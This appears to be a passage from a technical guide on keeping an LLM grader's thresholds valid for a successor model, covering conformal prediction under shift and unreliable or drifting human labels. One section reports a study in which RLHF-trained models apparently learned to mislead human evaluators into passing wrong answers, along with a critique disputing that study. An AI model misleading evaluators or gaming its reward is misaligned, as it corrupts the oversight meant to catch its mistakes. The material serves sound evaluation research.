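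An evaluator who needs only a few large groups can set a separate threshold for each instead of using weights. If the sets cover 95% of short outputs and 95% of long ones, they cover 95% of any mix of the two. Each threshold must be set from its own group's labels, so the threshold for long outputs would depend on only the 200 old labels on long outputs.

### A changed accuracy

Weights based on length or topic miss a change in how often outputs are correct. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas adapted the weighted method to label shift in 2021. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the approach is the same in both settings, and each observation is weighted in proportion to how much more likely it is in the new data. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the label.

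In the running example, correct outputs go from 60% to 80% of the total, so their weight is 1.33. Incorrect outputs go from 40% to 20%, so their weight is 0.50. The new output's label is unknown, so the evaluator tries both labels, using a weight of 1.33 when deciding whether "correct" belongs in the set and 0.50 when deciding whether "incorrect" does. The evaluator also doesn't know that the new accuracy is 80%, and would have to estimate it with the error-rate correction.

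Using a separate threshold for each label again removes the need for weights. The evaluator finds one threshold from the 600 correct old outputs and another from the 400 incorrect ones. If each threshold has 95% coverage for its own label, overall coverage is 95% regardless of the successor's accuracy.

Both versions need the strict form of label shift, or at least an unchanged distribution of the grader's confidence for each label. Fixed sensitivity and specificity aren't enough, because the grader could pass the same share of mistakes but with more confidence. If coverage for incorrect outputs fell from 95% to 75%, the grader would rule out "incorrect" for a quarter of the successor's mistakes, yet overall coverage would still be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91%.

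### A change the evaluator can't describe

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published a bound in 2023 that covers any kind of change. The evaluator chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, giving more weight to old outputs that seem relevant. Coverage can then fall below the target by at most:

sum over labeled outputs of (share of the weight × distance from exchangeability)

The distance measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes when one labeled output and the new one swap places. If the outputs are independent, the distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the two outputs' score distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of scores.

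Suppose an evaluator combines 100 fresh labels at full weight with 1,000 old labels at a weight of 0.1, and the total variation distance between old and new scores is 0.05. The old labels carry about half of the total weight, so coverage could fall by up to 0.5 × 2 × 0.05, or 5 points, from 95% to 90%. If the old labels had full weight, guaranteed coverage would be only 86%. Using only the fresh labels would avoid any loss, but the threshold would be less precise.

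The bound shows how much harm a change of a given size could do, but the evaluator still has to know that size. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that nobody can estimate it without labels on the new data.

### What weighting leaves unprotected

Weighted coverage depends on invariance, just as a weighted average does. Suppose weighting on length raises the threshold until the sets cover 99% of short outputs and 93.3% of long ones, or 95% overall on the successor's mix of lengths. If mistakes in the successor's long outputs are more persuasive and coverage there is 85%, overall coverage falls to 89%. Weights can't correct for a change in the human standard, even if they are based on the full text.

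The same example shows that coverage can be right on average but too low for a particular kind of output, in this case 93.3%, which is below the target. Separate thresholds can fix this for a few groups, but not for every possible kind of output. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, any method that guarantees coverage at every exact value of continuous features, whatever the data's distribution, must give intervals of infinite average length. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which groups matter, such as medical questions or long coding tasks, and collect enough labels in each.

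### Tests on language models

Lin and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, with a target of 90% coverage. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it fell below 90% on more than half the pairs.

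The method turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trains a classifier to estimate the weights. It also replaces the new question's weight with the largest of the old questions' weights, so that one unusual question can't make the set include every answer. This raised the median coverage of all 16 models, with the largest gains where the ordinary method had failed worst, but it also made the sets somewhat larger.

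The method weights only the questions, so it reduces to ordinary conformal prediction when the old and new models answer the same questions. Weighting the answers instead brings back the problem of poor overlap between the two models' texts. Limiting the new output's weight doesn't help in the length example with 50 labels either, because the largest weight on an old output is already 3.5.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied a selective rule like the one in *Trust or Escalate*. Six open language models extracted information, answered questions or classified text, and withheld an answer when their confidence was below a threshold. On new data from the same dataset, the most successful of three methods certified thresholds that met their error targets in all 80 cases in the main run. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets, the models exceeded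 a 10% error target in 14 of 16 tests, and adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't reduce that number.

These failures were partly unavoidable. Kotte shows that any rule must withhold at least this share of cases to meet its target:

minimum share withheld = (error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

The formula assumes that the rule withholds only wrong answers until it reaches the target, so real rules have to withhold more. In the 16 tests, the models' error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%, so a rule would have to withhold at least a third of the answers. An ordinary successor would require much less withholding. In the running example, the grader is wrong on 12% of the successor's outputs, so people must judge at least 7.4% of them to meet a 5% target. If specificity drops to 0.60, the grader is wrong on 16%, and people must judge at least 11.6%.

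Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the true result for every case, including those whose answers it withholds, and releases an answer only when it can certify the error rate. It met the target in all 16 tests. But an evaluator who uses a grader to save labels doesn't have all those results. Kotte proves that a rule that receives results only for the answers it releases can't guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it releases no answers.

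*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and can serve as graders. The tests changed the topic, the frequency of each label or the list of options. The paper combined several signs of uncertainty into a learned risk score and certified its threshold partly on two other shifted datasets. When this threshold determined which cases the model answered, the error rate among those cases exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. When the model answered only if a conformal set held a single option, the error rate exceeded the target in 9 to 14 tests. Some of that gap is expected, because the coverage of conformal sets doesn't limit the error rate among those with a single option.

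Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data don't represent. They also cite earlier work in which repeated fine-tuning made a model's prediction sets unreliable before its accuracy fell. In that work, recalibrating on each new task fixed the problem. The result concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, but it suggests that stable accuracy is weak evidence that an old threshold still works.

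None of these studies calibrates a grader on one release of a model and tests it on the next. The Chatbot Arena test in *Trust or Escalate* comes closest, because it changes the evaluated models and uses human labels, but it doesn't put the models in order of release.

### Choosing the rule on old labels and checking it on fresh ones

An evaluator can use old labels to choose a confidence threshold and fresh labels to test it, which avoids any assumption about how the new model differs from the old one. The fresh labels should cover a random sample of the new model's outputs that the grader would decide by itself. If the upper confidence limit on the grader's disagreement rate with people is below the target, the guarantee holds for the new model. A threshold that doesn't suit the new model will probably fail the test, which wastes the fresh labels but doesn't make the guarantee false.

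Suppose an evaluator will tolerate at most 10% disagreement and a 10% chance of wrongly approving the threshold, and the grader's true disagreement rate is 5%. With 100 fresh labels, the evaluator can accept up to 5 disagreements, and the threshold passes about 62% of the time. With 200, the limit is 14 and the threshold passes about 92% of the time. At 12 minutes per label, 200 labels take 40 hours.

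If the threshold fails, the evaluator can't keep trying stricter thresholds on the same labels until one passes, because each attempt adds another chance of wrongly approving a bad threshold. An evaluator who wants to try several thresholds should list them in advance and test them from the strictest down, stopping at the first failure.

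## What if the human labels are themselves less reliable on the new model's outputs?

If people miss some of the new model's mistakes, fresh labels can overstate its accuracy, and so will any correction that treats those labels as the truth. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. People's standards can also change between rounds of labeling. Evaluators can measure this change by having people label a mix of old and new outputs. Missed mistakes in the new model's outputs are harder to measure, because relabeling old outputs reveals little about them.

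### What missed mistakes do to the estimates

Suppose labelers pass every correct output but miss one in ten of the successor's mistakes. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct, they pass those 800 and 20 of the 200 incorrect ones, so the successor's measured accuracy is 0.82 instead of 0.80. With 100 labels, this 2-point error is small compared with the 7.5-point margin of error. With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval runs from 0.812 to 0.828 and excludes the true value.

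PPI also gives 0.82, because the rectifier comes from the same labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that PPI depends on human ratings and inherits their problems. A transport audit can even reject a correction that is right. In the running example, the old error rates give the successor's true accuracy of 0.80, but an audit against these labels would show a two-point error.

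A labeler has a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a grader does. If labelers miss one in ten of each model's mistakes, they score the predecessor at 0.64 and the successor at 0.82, and so measure the 20-point improvement as 18 points.

Missed mistakes also distort the grader's measured error rates, depending on whether the grader misses the same ones.

| Of the 20 mistakes people miss, the grader passes | Measured sensitivity (truth: 0.90) | Measured specificity (truth: 0.80) |
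|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 4, as expected if the errors are independent | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |

When human labelers miss errors, a grader that misses the same errors agrees with their labels more than a grader that catches them. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) warns that people and graders may agree only because they have similar biases, so evaluators may need to check the human labels too.

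### Do people miss more mistakes from some models?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version they were judging. The researchers recruited 35 people for the passages and 10 for the programs, and sampled 250 questions for each task. They counted missed mistakes only on questions that both versions had got wrong.

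| Task | What the training rewarded | Mistakes missed before RLHF | Mistakes missed after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of Chatbot Arena users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, and evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

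Differences this large could make a new model look more accurate than its predecessor when it isn't. If labelers missed 30% of the predecessor's mistakes in the running example, they would score it at 0.72 instead of 0.60. If the successor was also right 60% of the time but labelers missed 48% of its mistakes, they would score it at 0.79.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The original study still suggests that people can miss far more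 mistakes from one model than from another of similar accuracy, but evaluators can't use it to predict what will happen with an ordinary successor. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

People may miss more mistakes when the mistakes are smaller. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 55% of four-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 29% of two-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. Labelers with those overall rates on both models would score the predecessor at 0.76 and the successor at 0.83, so a 20-point improvement would appear to be only 7 points.

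Asking labelers how much they trust an output won't reliably reveal what they missed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed a flaw in a chain of reasoning trusted it almost as much as a flawless one, and omissions were the hardest flaws to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations could hide factual errors from evaluators. The outputs of a new model that writes more fluently and cites more may therefore be harder to label accurately.

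### Standards change between rounds of labeling

People may also judge the same output differently once they have seen better ones. Voters on Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and can mark both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

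A change in who was voting can't fully explain this. When the researchers compared each voter's later votes with the same voter's earlier ones, the rise was 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for prompt type and changes to the website, although the data didn't include the text of the prompts or answers.

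Judgments of which answer was better were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Old preferences between two answers may therefore stay usable longer than old pass-or-fail labels. The monthly rate probably won't apply to experts who follow written criteria, because Arena voters decide for themselves what counts as bad.

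Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely. Closer scrutiny would make the new labels more accurate than the old ones, but a higher standard would mean the two sets measure different things.

A change of labelers can look like a change in the model. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 scored recordings of an AI system that interviews job candidates. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the upward trend in the raw scores flattened. After adjustment for reviewer strictness, the scores showed the system's estimated reliability rising by 0.53 standard deviations over about five months. The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant, so if both became stricter together, the system would appear to get worse.

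### When two labels are reasonable

Labels can also change without anyone making a mistake or adopting a new standard. Suppose 750 of the new model's 1,000 outputs are clearly correct, 150 are clearly incorrect, and the other 100 could reasonably get either label. If labelers pass 50 of the ambiguous outputs in one round and 30 in the next, the accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish real differences in interpretation from careless errors and from the way people choose when forced to pick one of several reasonable options. They recommend letting people select every option they consider reasonable. In this example, the evaluator could then report an accuracy between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on how the ambiguous outputs are counted.

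Ignoring the ambiguity can also lead evaluators to choose a worse grader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper, tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Graders chosen by comparison with single-answer ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

### Relabeling old outputs blindly

The evaluator can separate a change in the labelers' standard from a change in the model by mixing a random sample of old outputs with the new ones and having the current labelers judge them all. The labelers shouldn't see the model's name or the earlier label. The evaluator might find, for example, that they now reject one in twenty of the outputs that earlier labelers would have passed.

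| | Share passed in the old round | Share passed now |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's outputs | 60% | 57% |
| Successor's outputs | – | 76% |

The successor's improvement is 16 points when its new labels are compared with the predecessor's old ones, and 19 points when both models are compared in the current round. The predecessor's drop from 60% to 57% measures the change in standard. To convert the successor's score to the old standard, the evaluator also has to assume that the change affected both models' outputs in the same way.

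Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeated item to check for this kind of change in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea both times without telling them. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, although the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The AI system had learned from the first round of ratings and seemed to choose better ideas in the second, but the gain disappeared once Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's ratings.

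Chen and colleagues show that a shared reference can work on a larger scale. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own trend. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also found that seeing a stronger model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so mixing old and new outputs probably won't distort the labels much.

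The number of old outputs to relabel depends on how many labels change:

change of standard = (labels that changed to pass − labels that changed to fail) ÷ outputs relabeled

McNemar's test checks whether the two kinds of change are equally common. It ignores labels that stayed the same, because they don't show which way the standard moved. The table assumes 10% of labels change, which is close to the rate of disagreement between the two groups of labelers in the study by Peng and colleagues.

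| Old outputs relabeled | Expected changed labels | Margin of error on the change of standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 8.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6.2 points |
| 300 | 30 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 points |

If five or fewer labels change, the exact version of the test can't give a significant result at the 5% level, even when all the changes are in the same direction. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the labeling standard requires relabeling about 310 outputs, which takes 62 hours at 12 minutes each.

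In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each labeled 80 items twice without being told that the items were repeats. The first annotator kept 61 labels and the second kept 67. Only seven of the first annotator's changes and two of the second's involved "annoying", the label the study was about. The second annotator had used that label more often in a later batch, but two changes were too few to show whether their standard had moved.

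Relabeling old outputs can't show whether people miss more of the successor's mistakes, just as regrading those outputs can't show whether the grader does. To measure this, experts can recheck a random sample of the successor's passed outputs, with more time and access to sources. In the running example, 20 of the 820 outputs that people pass are wrong. If the experts catch every mistake, they would find about five in a sample of 200, which would lower the estimated accuracy by about 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

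### Estimating errors without a perfect reference

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method in 1980 for estimating the error rates of two medical tests when neither is perfect. It applies both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Here, the tests are the grader and the human labeler, and the populations are the predecessor's and successor's outputs.

Suppose the labelers pass all correct outputs and miss one in ten mistakes from either model, and that their errors are independent of the grader's. The counts per 1,000 outputs are:

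| | Both pass | Only the grader passes | Only the labeler passes | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 548 | 72 | 92 | 288 |
| Successor | 724 | 36 | 96 | 144 |

The counts in each row add up to 1,000, so each row provides three independent frequencies, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: two accuracies, two sensitivities and two specificities. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for two positive tests, which here becomes:

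share that both pass = accuracy × grader's sensitivity × labeler's sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − grader's specificity) × (1 − labeler's specificity)

For the successor, this is 0.80 × 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.724. Solving all six equations gives the true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.80, whereas the human labels alone give 0.64 and 0.82. The evaluator also has to assume that the grader and the labelers do better than chance, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" gives a second solution that fits the counts equally well.

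The method assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on both models, and that the labelers' are too. This is stronger than the usual invariance assumption, which covers only the grader. If people catch all the predecessor's mistakes but miss one in ten of the successor's, the method estimates the successor's accuracy at about 0.82, so it fails to correct the problem the evaluator is worried about.

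The method also assumes that the human label and the grader's verdict are independent once we know whether an output is correct. This assumption fails if people and the grader tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose people miss one in ten mistakes from each model, and the grader passes every mistake they miss. The counts then look almost as they would if people were always right and the grader's specificity were 0.89 instead of 0.80. The method again estimates the successor's accuracy at about 0.82.

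Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 labeled outputs from each model, the margin of error on the successor's accuracy is about 5 points, compared with 2.4 for the labels alone. With only 100 fresh labels, it is about 14 points. Larger samples may be necessary when one outcome is rare. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of tuberculosis tests for cattle, calculates that estimating a test's sensitivity to within about 5 points would take 50,000 samples.

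*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives a rule under which adding a third test removes the need for a second population. An evaluator could therefore use human labels and two graders on the successor's outputs alone, without assuming that any error rates carried over from the predecessor. This requires all three to make independent errors, and graders often share mistakes. Some versions of the method allow for shared errors, but they add unknowns, and *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the results depend on the statistical model chosen. A check that fails for different reasons, such as running a program or looking up a citation, would be a better third test than another language model.
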